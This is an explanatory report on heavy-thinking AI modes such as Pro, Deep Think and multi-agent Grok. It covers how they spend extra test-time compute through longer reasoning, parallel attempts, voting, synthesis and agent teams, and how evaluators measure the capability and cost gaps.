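# Heavy-thinking AI models: how they differ from standard chat models, how the gap is measured, and why public documentation lags

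## Background: models, tokens and thinking time

A heavy-thinking mode is a product or setting in which an AI system uses many times the usual computation on a single question. Developers do this by letting a model reason for longer, running many attempts at the question in parallel, or combining the work of several copies of a model. OpenAI sells such modes under the name Pro, Google under the name Deep Think, and xAI as a multi-agent version of its Grok model. Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the computation a system uses while a trained model answers a question. It is separate from training compute, which the developer uses beforehand to build the model.

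A heavy-thinking mode often runs on the same trained model that ordinary subscribers use. Readers therefore can't tell from the model's name alone whether a published test score or safety result also holds for the heavy-thinking mode.

### Weights, tokens and the cost of an answer

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are adjusted during training and stay fixed while people use the model. It takes in and produces text as tokens, chunks that average roughly three-quarters of an English word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the text, and runs the function again, so a 300-token reply takes about 300 runs.

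In one run, each weight in use takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. That gives a rule of thumb for the cost:

operations ≈ 2 × (weights in use) × (tokens)

DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released for anyone to download, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. Each token therefore takes about 74 billion operations, and a 300-token reply takes about 22 trillion. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the total rises to about 1,500 trillion, nearly 70 times as much. Running sixteen such attempts in parallel takes over a thousand times the computation of the quick reply, using the same weights.

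The rule is rough because it leaves out most of the computation in attention, the step in which a model relates each new token to the text before it. That computation grows as the text gets longer, so the rule underestimates the computation needed for very long reasoning.

*Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the model's starting price for developers as $10 per million output tokens, doubling to $20 on December 1. At the higher price, the 300-token reply costs about half a cent, or about 40 cents if the 20,000 reasoning tokens are counted as output.

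OpenAI counts reasoning as output. According to its guide to reasoning models, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a problem. Developers pay for these tokens and can see how many were used, but cannot read them. OpenAI recommends that developers who are starting out leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and visible output. If a request hits its limit while the model is still reasoning, the developer can pay for the whole attempt and get no visible text.

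### How models came to reason before answering

Earlier chat models learned to predict the next token in a large body of text, then learned to write helpful replies from examples and human ratings. Asking them to write out intermediate steps often improved their answers, but their training had not rewarded them for reasoning that led to correct answers.

Developers improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. They collect problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result or programming tasks with automatic tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, including its reasoning, and a checker marks the results. The training software then adjusts the weights to make the token choices in successful attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats on new problems. Nobody has to write example reasoning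 for the model to copy. An attempt that catches its own mistakes, or abandons a bad approach in time, is more likely to end in a correct answer, so training reinforces those habits. They also use more tokens, and reasoning tends to grow longer as training goes on.

OpenAI previewed the first widely known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. The heavy version followed in December, when Fortune (2024) reported a new ChatGPT Pro plan that included access to an expanded o1 and cost $200 a month, ten times the price of the Plus plan. OpenAI later sold that version to developers for $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens, according to its *o1-pro* page, where the company explains the difference from o1 only as "more compute to think harder". The successor, o3-pro, cost $20 and $80 for the same amounts, according to OpenAI's *o3-pro*.

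OpenAI had not published o1's training recipe or full reasoning text. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 with visible reasoning, a paper on the training method, and the weights, so other developers could run a strong reasoning model themselves. DeepSeek also trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without the usual stage of learning from worked examples. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a set of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

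By mid-2025, every major laboratory had adopted some form of extra thinking time, according to ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. ARC Prize runs a well-known benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. Its tasks are abstract visual puzzles, and it lists the cost per task beside each score because developers can raise accuracy by using more compute. In one pair of entries from that period, the more expensive model scored slightly lower. OpenAI's o3 at high effort solved 60.8% of the puzzles in the first version of the benchmark at 50 cents per task, while o3-pro, the heavy version, solved 59.3% at $4.16 per task. Both models are long out of date, but the reason for listing cost beside score still holds.

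### What one brand name can cover

A person who says "I asked ChatGPT" may have used any of several quite different things:

- **A standard chat model** answers at once or after brief reasoning. This is what most people meet.
- **A reasoning model at some effort level** writes a longer chain of reasoning first. The effort level is a setting, such as low or high, that tells the model how much to reason.
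- **A heavy-thinking mode** spends many times more again, usually on parallel attempts or several agents whose work the system then combines.

In August 2025 these were still visibly separate parts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, a deeper reasoning model, and a router that chose between them in real time. (In a system card, a developer reports a model's tests, limits and safeguards; Google calls its shorter version a model card.) The router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on signals such as how often users switched models themselves. The heavy version, gpt-5-thinking-pro, was the reasoning model run with parallel test-time compute.

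Routing helped people who didn't want to choose a model themselves, but also made it harder to know which model had produced an answer. With GPT-5.5, users could turn automatic switching on or off. If they left it on, ChatGPT might show no sign of reasoning when a question had gone to the Thinking model and the reasoning was short, according to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 help page. OpenAI has since stopped the Instant setting from switching automatically to a higher thinking level in most company and university workspaces, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. Smaller business customers still have a setting that allows this.

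OpenAI said in the GPT-5 card that it planned to merge its fast and deep models into one, and it has mostly done so. In early December 2026, ChatGPT's menu offers five thinking levels: Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, when a user selects GPT-6, a single model, GPT-6 Sol, handles every level from Instant to Extra High. The standard chat model and the reasoning model are now one set of weights with an adjustable thinking level. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol, it said it wanted a move to higher effort to feel as if the model were taking extra time.

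Unlike the four lower levels, Pro runs on GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model than Sol. The recent GPT-6.2 update changed the model behind the lower levels but left Pro on GPT-6, so there is no GPT-6.2 Pro. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest top model, as the choice for the hardest projects. It is available in OpenAI's Work and Codex products but does not power Pro. A user with the update who switches from Extra High to Pro therefore gets more thinking but also a different model from an older generation, so extra thinking is only one possible reason for a better answer.

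The change can also be automatic. When subscribers on the $200 plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, the service switches them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium, an older model at an ordinary effort level.

Developers who use the models through OpenAI's API, the interface for other software, get finer controls. The effort setting can be "none", "minimal", "low", "medium", "high", "xhigh" or "max", though few models accept all seven. The setting is only guidance, because the models use fewer tokens on simple tasks at any level. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models also have a separate switch between standard and pro mode. OpenAI treats the two controls as independent, so a developer can ask for pro mode at low effort or standard mode at maximum effort, and the names don't show which of these combinations uses more tokens.

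OpenAI notes in its advice on managing usage that higher effort does not always give a better result, and that Astra at Low effort can outperform Sol at High. Running several agents does not require a special mode. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as trained to split work among subagents that run in parallel, and gives developers a prompt that makes it do so more often. A customer can also build something much like a heavy-thinking mode out of a standard one with a suitable scaffold, meaning software that calls a model repeatedly and gives it tools.

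List prices are therefore a poor guide to what a question will cost. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) reported a test by the software developer Simon Willison, who asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. He published 18 drawings made from the same request with different models and effort levels, and the cost depended on both.

### Heavy-thinking modes on sale

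Prices in this market change quickly. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* shows that the company recently added a $500 plan above its $100 and $200 plans, and reversed a cut to the $200 plan that it had announced in September. This report therefore gives dates for the terms below. Those for xAI and Moonshot AI are launch terms from 2025.

| Developer | Heavy-thinking mode | Access and price |
|---|---|---|
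| OpenAI, in ChatGPT | GPT-6 Pro, which runs on GPT-6 Astra; also the older GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | Pro plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month, with usage limits; also Business and Enterprise plans (December 2026) |
| OpenAI, for developers | Pro reasoning mode on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models | The model's standard token rates, charged on more tokens (December 2026) |
| Google | Deep Think | Launched for Google AI Ultra subscribers in August 2025; the Ultra plan starts at $100 a month in the US (November 2026) |
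| xAI | Grok 4 Heavy, in which several agents work on one question | $300 a month (at launch, July 2025) |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 at its highest effort level | $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (July 2026) |
| Moonshot AI, open weights | Kimi K2 Thinking in "heavy mode", with eight parallel attempts | Free to download; the user pays for the computing (November 2025) |

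The Anthropic entry fits the definition only loosely because it is the top setting on an effort scale rather than a separate product. The open-weight entry is also a loose fit because its heavy mode is a procedure for running a model many times, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can change the number of attempts.

Google AI Ultra's $100 is the plan's lowest price, so a Deep Think user might pay more. The OpenAI subscriptions are hard to compare for a different reason. The company confirms that each Pro plan has a weekly limit on GPT-6 Pro messages, and that the two cheaper plans differ in how they share that limit with GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, but neither of its two help pages on the subject gives the number of messages. Buyers can find the monthly fee there, but they can't work out the price per question.

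Documentation is even vaguer about waiting times. OpenAI warned that some requests to o3-pro could take several minutes, and it offers developers a background mode, in which a program submits a question and checks back later for the answer. Its guide to this mode also gives "several minutes" for complex problems and names GPT-5.2 Pro, a model several generations old, as an example. OpenAI gives no figure for GPT-6 Pro on its help page about ChatGPT's models, where it advises only that Pro models suit "difficult tasks and longer-running workflows".

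## How heavy-thinking systems work

Commercial heavy-thinking modes combine longer reasoning, parallel attempts and teams of agents, but their developers describe the combination only in outline. Researchers have published enough to show how each method works and where the extra computation is wasted.

### One longer line of reasoning

In serial thinking, the model keeps writing, and each new token depends on the text before it. This means the model can detect an earlier mistake and try another approach. For example, a model solving an equation might put its solution back into the original, find that the two sides don't match, and look for the error. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement for that family of models, describes the "max" effort level as extra time to explore alternatives, run checks and revise.

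Revision can also spoil a good answer. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its own answers to competition mathematics problems. Each training example contained up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. None included a right answer that should be left unchanged, and in use the model turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones.

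A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each round of revision turns a wrong answer right with chance a, and a right answer wrong with chance b. After many rounds, the share of right answers settles at

a / (a + b)

wherever it started. If a is 20% and b is 5%, the share settles at 80%. If b is 38%, it settles at about 34%, and further rounds add nothing. Real revisions don't succeed at fixed rates, but the calculation explains why Snell and colleagues did not simply accept the last answer in a chain. They took a vote over all the answers in it, or had a separate scoring model choose one.

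PaLM 2 is an old model, and today's reasoning models learn to correct themselves through reinforcement learning, so the 38% figure does not apply to them. But Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), which describes how the Chinese company built a large open-weight reasoning model, notes that even advanced models still often struggle to judge their own solutions without an answer key. Meituan therefore added a training phase, used when progress stalled, in which the model graded its own attempts.

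Serial thinking is also slow because the model generates tokens one at a time, so ten times as much reasoning takes at least ten times as long. Separate attempts can run at the same time on different hardware, and the user waits only for the slowest.

### Several attempts at the same question

Because the software draws each token at random, a model can write a different solution every time it gets the same question. Let p be the chance that one attempt is right. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

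1 − (1 − p)^k

because the only way to miss is for all k attempts to fail. Take a question that the model gets right 30% of the time. One attempt fails with chance 0.7, and eight attempts all fail with chance 0.7^8, or about 6%. There is therefore a 94% chance that a right answer is somewhere among the eight.

The gains from extra attempts shrink quickly. Four attempts give 76%, and going from four to eight adds 18 points. Going from eight to sixteen doubles the computation but adds less than six points.

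The system must select one of the eight answers to give the user. If it selects a right answer 80% of the time when there is at least one, it succeeds 0.8 × 94%, or about 75%, of the time. That is two and a half times the success rate of a single attempt, but 19 percentage points lower than with perfect selection. A good set of automatic tests can make selection nearly perfect in programming, and a proof checker can do the same in formal mathematics, but most questions have neither.

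The formula also gives too high a figure when people apply it to a whole test. In *HEAVYSKILL*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Thinking eight attempts at each problem in BeyondAIME, a set of difficult mathematics problems. On average, 69.9% of the attempts were right. With p at 0.699, the formula predicts at least one right attempt on more than 99.9% of the problems. The actual figure was 86.0%, and doubling the number of attempts to sixteen raised it only to 91.0%.

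The attempts come from the same weights, so they share gaps in knowledge and a tendency to misread particular problems. When one attempt fails, the others are more likely to fail too. In other words, p differs from question to question. Suppose two models both average 30% on a single attempt. The first has a 30% chance on every question, so with eight attempts it has a 94% chance of getting at least one right. The second has a 60% chance on half the questions and no chance on the rest, so eight attempts raise its average to about 50%, and more attempts can't raise it above that.

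Differences in difficulty between questions can only lower the result. The average of (1 − p)^k across questions is never smaller than the value given by the average p, so putting a test's average score into the formula gives an upper limit. The result reaches that limit only if every question is equally hard for the model.

One remedy, suggested by Wang and colleagues, is to tell the model to use different strategies in its parallel attempts, such as algebra in one and geometry in another. This may help when the model has a workable method but tends not to use it, though it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

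### Votes and scoring models

The selector that takes the least computation is a majority vote, in which software counts the final answers and returns the most common one. The right answer can win without a majority of the attempts. If 30% of attempts are right and every wrong attempt gives a different wrong answer, a vote over eight attempts succeeds about 77% of the time, and success becomes nearly certain with more attempts.

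Now suppose that the problem contains a trap that leads 40% of attempts to the same wrong answer, while 30% give the right answer and the remaining 30% are scattered among other answers. With eight attempts, the vote succeeds about 37% of the time if the software breaks ties at random, which is slightly better than a single attempt. With 100 attempts, it succeeds about 11% of the time, because more attempts make the vote more likely to select the most common answer, which is wrong here. Yet the chance that at least one of the 100 attempts is right is practically 100%.

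Voting lowered scores in some of the results that Wang and colleagues published. GPT-5 Thinking averaged 69.9% over eight attempts on BeyondAIME, but a vote over those attempts scored 67.0%. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking averaged 85.3% over sixteen attempts, and voting reduced that to 80.3%. One possible reason for the GPQA drop is that the test is multiple choice, with only three wrong options per question, so incorrect attempts are more likely to match than they would be on an open question.

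A more basic limit is that voting needs answers that software can match, such as a number or a letter. Programs and essays are hard to vote on because two good ones rarely, if ever, have the same text.

In best-of-N selection, a scoring model scores N attempts and the system returns the one with the highest score. Researchers train the scorer on solutions known to be right or wrong. It can score finished solutions or individual steps. Scoring each step lets the system drop a bad line of reasoning before the model finishes writing it. Snell and colleagues trained a step-by-step scorer and compared two ways of using it. The first was a form of best-of-N that uses both the number of attempts that reach the same answer and the score of each attempt. The second was beam search, which extends only the most promising partial solutions after each step.

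Beam search did better than best-of-N when the system had computation for only a few attempts, but it lost this advantage and fell behind as the budget grew towards 256 attempts. On the easier questions, its accuracy declined with more computation. Snell and colleagues found that the search was producing solutions that scored well even though they repeated steps that added no information or were only one or two steps long.

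A scoring model makes mistakes, and a larger set of candidates is more likely to include a wrong answer that the model scores too highly. The worked example above assumed that the selector finds a right answer four times in five, but that rate may not hold when the number of attempts rises from eight to 800.

### Writing a new answer from the attempts

A third kind of selector is a model that reads all the attempts and writes a new answer, a method researchers call synthesis or summarisation. It works on questions where voting is useless. The model can choose a minority answer with a better argument, or combine the set-up from one attempt with the last step from another.

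Meituan has published such a design in full for its LongCat model, which has 560 billion weights and uses about 27 billion of them for each token. The procedure, which Meituan calls Heavy Thinking mode, has two stages:

1. The model makes several attempts at the question in parallel, using tools such as code execution where the task allows.
2. Software puts the attempts into a prompt, and a summary model reasons about them and writes the final response.

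The prompt includes the answer from each attempt but leaves out the reasoning, presumably to limit its length. Eight attempts with 20,000 tokens of reasoning each would give the summary model 160,000 tokens to process before it began writing. Without the reasoning, the summary model may detect that two attempts disagree but not where they diverged. To handle later turns of a conversation, the software keeps a record of earlier messages, and the summary model has to write in the same style and format as an ordinary reply. The summary model can use the same weights as the first-stage model or different ones. Meituan also gave it extra reinforcement learning for this job.

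Meituan reports that heavy mode raised LongCat's score from 78.6% to 86.8% on IMO-AnswerBench, a test built from olympiad-level problems, and from 80.5% to 85.2% on GPQA-Diamond. On Meituan's own AMO-Bench, the gain was 4.4 points on the English version and 10.7 points on the Chinese version, where the score without heavy mode was lower. Meituan's results table has heavy-mode scores only for mathematics and GPQA, so it does not show whether the method helps LongCat with programming or web research.

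Those figures compare heavy mode with a single run, and a plain vote would have produced some of the gain. Meituan says its method consistently beats voting, and by more as the budget grows. *HEAVYSKILL* gives the numbers for that comparison, but it comes from the same LongCat team, so the two sources are not independent.

The HEAVYSKILL experiments used models from several companies without further training. Each model made eight or sixteen attempts at a problem. The software then shortened the attempts to fit in the prompt, shuffled them so that their order would not matter, and had the same model summarize them four times. The prompt instructs the model to examine each attempt critically, not to follow the majority, and to solve the problem again if all the attempts look wrong. The table below shows some results from eight attempts. The synthesis column gives the average accuracy of the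 four summaries, and the last column gives the accuracy a perfect selector would reach.

| Model and test | Average attempt | Majority vote | Synthesis | At least one attempt right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, BeyondAIME | 69.9% | 67.0% | 79.5% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BeyondAIME | 83.1% | 83.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, BeyondAIME | 76.8% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 87.0% |
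| Claude 4.5 Thinking, BeyondAIME | 58.9% | 66.0% | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Thinking, HMMT | 66.3% | 66.7% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT | 78.3% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 90.0% |

Synthesis beat the average attempt in every row, but it did not always beat voting. On BeyondAIME, it outscored voting by 12.5 points for GPT-5 and 9 points for Gemini 3 Pro. The difference on the same test was two points or less for DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and GLM 4.6, and voting scored higher for Claude 4.5. Voting also led by seven points for GPT-OSS-20B on HMMT, a student mathematics tournament, but this version has only 30 problems, so the lead amounts to two problems. These models are about a year old. Synthesis seems better than voting for strong models on hard problems, but these results don't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that it "consistently outperforms" the older methods.

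A second experiment shows more clearly what the summary step does. Wang and colleagues had a small model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, attempt 10,000 questions sixteen times each. Among the questions where fewer than half the attempts were right, the summary step solved more than 500 and left about 1,400 unsolved. Where more than half were right, it kept the right answer over 98% of the time and did worse on only about 30 questions. A vote would usually have missed most of those 500, because it gives no extra weight to a good argument that only a few attempts found.

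Recognising a good argument may also be easier than producing one. Wang and colleagues tried Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the summary model, although it solves only 12.8% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, a school maths competition, on its own. Its answers were still more accurate than the average of the attempts it read. They conclude that the second stage depends more on general skill at analysing and summarising than on the ability to solve the problem.

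Synthesis can find a correct answer that none of the attempts contained. On IMO-AnswerBench, at least one of Kimi K2's attempts was right on 85.3% of problems, while at least one of its summaries was right on 88.0%, so some summaries must have solved problems that every attempt missed. According to the paper, the summaries beat the attempts on this measure in nearly half of the trials. In the paper's main table of mathematics and science results, however, they do so only once, although they often tie.

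The paper makes a more serious slip in discussing programming. It says GPT-OSS-20B rose from 69.7% to 85.5% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, but in the paper's table, 85.5% is the share of problems on which at least one of the four summaries was right. A user gets only one summary, and the average accuracy of a summary was 69.2%, slightly below that of a single attempt. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended chat, all five models scored slightly lower with synthesis than without it.

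The model can repeat the summary step, reading its earlier summaries along with the original attempts. In trials of up to four rounds, the average summary improved, but the chance that at least one summary was right fell markedly. This suggests that the summaries were growing more alike and that their shared mistakes were becoming harder to correct.

### Dividing a task among agents

In the methods above, every attempt tackles the whole question. A system can instead divide the question among agents. An agent here is a copy of a model that has its own instructions and works through a series of steps, often with tools such as web search.

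According to OpenAI's developer guide for GPT-5.6, a primary agent splits the task among subagents, which work in parallel and return their results. The primary agent then writes the final answer. The "ultra" setting in ChatGPT works this way, with four agents by default. In a programming example from OpenAI, three agents review the same software change. One looks for errors, one for security problems and one for missing tests. The request also includes an instruction to reconcile duplicate or conflicting findings.

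When a system divides a task among agents, every necessary part has to succeed, whereas one success is enough when it repeats the whole task. If a task has four parts and each agent gets its part right 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 0.9^4, or 66%, of the time. If the primary agent checks the parts and fixes half of the failures, each part succeeds 95% of the time and the whole task 81% of the time. Careful checking can therefore improve results as much as better subagents would.

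Dividing a job among agents saves time. If a job takes one agent an hour, including 20 minutes to plan the work and combine the results, four agents can share the other 40 minutes and finish in half an hour. A hundred agents would still need the 20 minutes. Each agent also has its own room for reading and reasoning, which helps when a task involves more documents than one model can take in.

OpenAI says ultra uses more tokens to get better results faster, and reports scores two to three points above a single agent on three tests. It also ran two of those tests with sixteen agents. Developers can build something similar through OpenAI's API, but the HEAVYSKILL procedure is even easier to reuse. Its creators wrote it as a plain text document that a coordinating agent can follow, and they report that the document worked unchanged in Anthropic's Claude Code and in other scaffolds.

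xAI offers a choice between one agent and several. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists a single-agent and a multi-agent mode, both with access to the company's internal tools. The card's only clue to how the agents differ comes from a test that xAI could not run. A standard honesty test replaces the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. xAI left out the multi-agent mode because the replacement would have interfered with "each subagent's instructions". So the subagents do have instructions of their own. xAI's developer documentation gives the number of agents as four, or sixteen at higher effort, and describes a leader agent that combines their work into the final answer.

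### How much thinking a question needs

Extra computation helps much more on some questions than on others. Snell and colleagues made the early case for allocating it by difficulty. They sorted 500 test problems into five levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts, then tried different ways of using a fixed amount of computation at each level.

On easy problems, the best way to use the available computation was to revise one answer repeatedly, because the first attempt was usually on the right track and needed only small fixes in places. On harder problems, it was better to make several separate attempts to find a promising approach, and to revise each one somewhat. On the hardest problems, no method made much progress. By choosing the best method for each difficulty level, the system could match ordinary best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation.

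That saving excludes the compute spent estimating each problem's difficulty, as Snell and colleagues acknowledge. They also estimated difficulty without an answer key, by averaging the scorer's marks, but this too took 2,048 attempts per problem. A practical system would need a method that uses much less compute.

They also compared extra thinking with a bigger model, giving the small model and one with about 14 times as many weights the same total computation. On easy and medium problems, extra thinking was often the better use of that computation, particularly if the model would not have to answer very many questions. On the hardest problems, the larger model usually did better. Repeated attempts help with problems a model can already solve some of the time, so they are of little use when its chance of success on each attempt is close to zero.

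Most tests of parallel thinking ignore these differences and give every question the same number of attempts. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, measured how many of those attempts are wasted. They tested all 84 combinations of four models, seven question sets and three kinds of selector, with up to 128 attempts per question. For each combination, they found the smallest number of attempts that gave the best score on the whole set. They then found the smallest number that gave the best result on each question, and divided it by the number for the whole set. A result of 0.25 means the question needed only a quarter of the attempts it received.

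The average was below one half in 78 of the 84 combinations, so more than half of the shared budget was redundant for the typical question. In an extreme case, the average was 0.06 for a small Qwen model answering fairly standard mathematics problems by majority vote.

A minority of questions causes the waste. Some questions are so easy that the first attempt is always right, and others are so hard that every attempt fails, so one attempt does as well as 128 for both groups. On a third group, accuracy falls towards zero with more attempts because the vote settles on a common wrong answer. Accuracy climbs steadily with more attempts only on a fourth group. Those questions gain so much that they raise the best budget for the whole set, and all the other questions get that budget too.

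The models in this study had only four to eight billion weights, probably far fewer than commercial models have. The researchers also defined waste strictly, counting attempts on questions the model never solved as redundant even though nobody could have known beforehand that those attempts would fail. Still, the pattern arises because questions differ in difficulty, which is also true for larger models. The researchers' remedy is a small predictor that examines the model's internal activity as it reads a question and sets the number of attempts before any begin. It cut both waiting time and memory use by more than half and changed accuracy by less than 2%.

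The HEAVYSKILL document handles the problem more crudely, by instructing the coordinating agent to start parallel attempts for complex reasoning but not for simple factual questions or casual conversation. Subscribers who pick a heavy-thinking mode from a menu make that judgement themselves, usually without knowing which of the four groups a question belongs to.

### What developers have confirmed

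Meituan notes that the details of other companies' heavy-thinking modes remain "largely undisclosed". The table separates what the developers have said from what outsiders can only infer.

| System | Confirmed by the developer | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Pro mode | It does more model work than standard mode and returns one final answer; the GPT-5 version used parallel compute | Current versions also make parallel attempts, and a model merges them |
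| OpenAI's ultra setting | Four agents by default; a primary agent delegates the work and writes the final synthesis | The primary agent's checking accounts for part of the gain |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Parallel thinking, with additional reinforcement learning | A synthesis step combines the lines of thought, and newer versions work in a similar way |
| xAI's Grok 4.20, multi-agent mode | Four agents, or sixteen at higher effort; subagents have their own instructions, and a leader agent writes the final answer | The leader's checking accounts for part of any gain |
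| Meituan's LongCat, heavy mode | Parallel attempts, then a summary model; the weights are public | Little, because others can run it |

In its guide to reasoning models, OpenAI states that Pro mode "aggregates the model work performed to produce the final answer" and charges for those tokens at the usual rates. This could mean that the system merges several attempts, or equally that OpenAI adds up the tokens from all the work behind an answer for billing. A page on GPT-5.6 says only that Pro mode does "more model work" to improve reliability. The firmest evidence is still the mention of parallel test-time compute in the older GPT-5 system card.

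Synthesis is still the best guess for most of these products. Voting doesn't work for the essays, plans and programs people request, and each product returns a single finished answer. OpenAI has confirmed a synthesis step for ultra, and xAI has confirmed one for its multi-agent mode. Moonshot AI and Meituan, which are open-weight developers, both generate parallel attempts and then combine them. A company could also use a private scoring model to discard weak attempts before synthesis, and outsiders couldn't tell.

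An outsider who copies the procedure may not get the same results, because some developers also train the model for the task. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes a system that tests "multiple hypotheses at once" and says Google trained it with new reinforcement learning techniques on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data. Google also gave it access to a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems. Running the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro many times and summarising the results would reproduce the parallel attempts, but not that training.

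## How the capability gap is measured

People who ask how much better a heavy-thinking mode is may mean any of three comparisons, and the same test results can give a different winner for each.

### Three gaps

The **same-weights gap** is the difference between one trained model's scores with a small and a large test-time compute budget, so it isolates the effect of that compute. The **as-sold gap** is the difference between the scores of two products as customers get them, with whatever model, tools and effort level the seller has chosen. ChatGPT's step from Extra High to Pro is an as-sold gap because it changes the model as well as the amount of thinking. The **equal-cost gap** is the difference between the scores of two systems that cost the same per question.

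Take two invented systems:

| Cost per question | System A | System B | Equal-cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 50% | B leads by 10 points |
| $10 | 50% | 55% | B leads by 5 points |
| $100 | 60% | 60% | None |
| $1,000 | 70% | 65% | A leads by 5 points |

Between the cheapest setting and the most expensive, A gains 30 points and B gains 15, so A makes better use of extra compute. B is still the better choice for someone with $10 to spend on a question. Depending on which settings the developers sell, either company could accurately advertise a 20-point lead. If A's developer sells only the $1,000 setting and B's sells only the $1 setting, customers will see A ahead by 20 points. If A's developer sells only the $1 setting and B's sells only the $100 setting, they will see B ahead by 20 points.

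The table also shows what a given score costs. Reaching 50% costs $10 with A and $1 with B, while reaching 60% costs $100 with either. A buyer who knows what accuracy they need may find this more useful than a difference in points.

### The capability curve

A capability curve plots a system's score against the test-time compute it was allowed. The example above gives four points on such a curve for each invented system, while an ordinary benchmark result gives only one. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argues that single-number benchmarks obscure what models can do and proposes that evaluators publish the curves.

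Evaluators can test a model separately at several effort levels and join the points. With agents they can also set one large budget and record when each run first succeeds, which is the method that McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used. If run i ends with a best score of s, and first reached that score after κ tokens, its contribution to the curve at a budget of t tokens is

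S(t) = s if t ≥ κ, and 0 otherwise

The curve is the average of S(t) over all runs. Suppose an agent tries a task five times with a limit of 10 million tokens. It succeeds in three runs, after 1 million, 3 million and 8 million tokens, and fails in the other two. The curve rises to 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 3 million and 60% at 8 million.

An evaluator who had stopped those runs at 5 million tokens would have reported 40%. That figure is correct for a 5-million-token budget but only a lower bound on what the agent can do. The same holds for any curve that is still rising at the cut-off. To check for this, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the largest budget with the score at half that budget:

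growth at the cap = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

Dividing the gain from one doubling by log10(2), about 0.301, converts it into points per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 61% at 10 million gains about 3.3 points per tenfold increase. The researchers call a curve flat when this gain is below one point, so this curve is still rising.

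A curve can flatten before the model reaches its limit, because a cap on the number of steps, a time-out or poor handling of long conversations can stop an agent from using the tokens it has left. A curve built from first successes can never fall or show harm from overthinking, because a run keeps its credit even if the model later replaces the right answer with a wrong one.

### What a logarithmic axis hides

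Budgets vary so much that most of these charts use a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step multiplies the cost by ten. System A then appears as a rising straight line. On an ordinary axis ten centimetres wide, its first three points would fall within the first centimetre. System A's first ten-point improvement adds $9 to the cost of a question, the next $90, and the last $900.

In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord explains how a logarithmic horizontal axis can make progress look better than it is. Technology charts more often have a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes exponential progress look merely steady. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic, a straight line means that costs must grow exponentially to keep progress constant. OpenAI's launch chart for o1 had a logarithmic horizontal axis with no numbers on it.

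Ord points out that brute force produces a similar chart. In an experiment called *Large Language Monkeys*, researchers ran models up to thousands of times per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The share of problems solved also rose in a nearly straight line between about 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but the published o1 chart gave little evidence of it.

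Ord's other example is the December 2024 chart that made OpenAI's o3 famous. An early version, o3-preview, scored 76% on ARC Prize's puzzles at its cheaper setting and 88% at its more expensive one, while versions of o1 had reached at most 32%. But the cheaper setting used over ten times as much compute as the cheapest o1 setting, and the more expensive one used over a thousand times as much. OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on puzzles from the benchmark's public training set. The chart had no point at which the two models cost the same to run, so nobody outside OpenAI could work out the gap at equal cost. Ord estimated that costs were falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold difference would take about five years to close, so the top score would become affordable around 2030.

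If a system becomes cheaper by a constant factor, its whole curve on this kind of chart moves left. Ord regards that as a modest gain when costs are exponential, and would be more impressed by a steeper slope or a higher plateau. In the invented example, A has the steeper slope, though B is better at every budget below $100.

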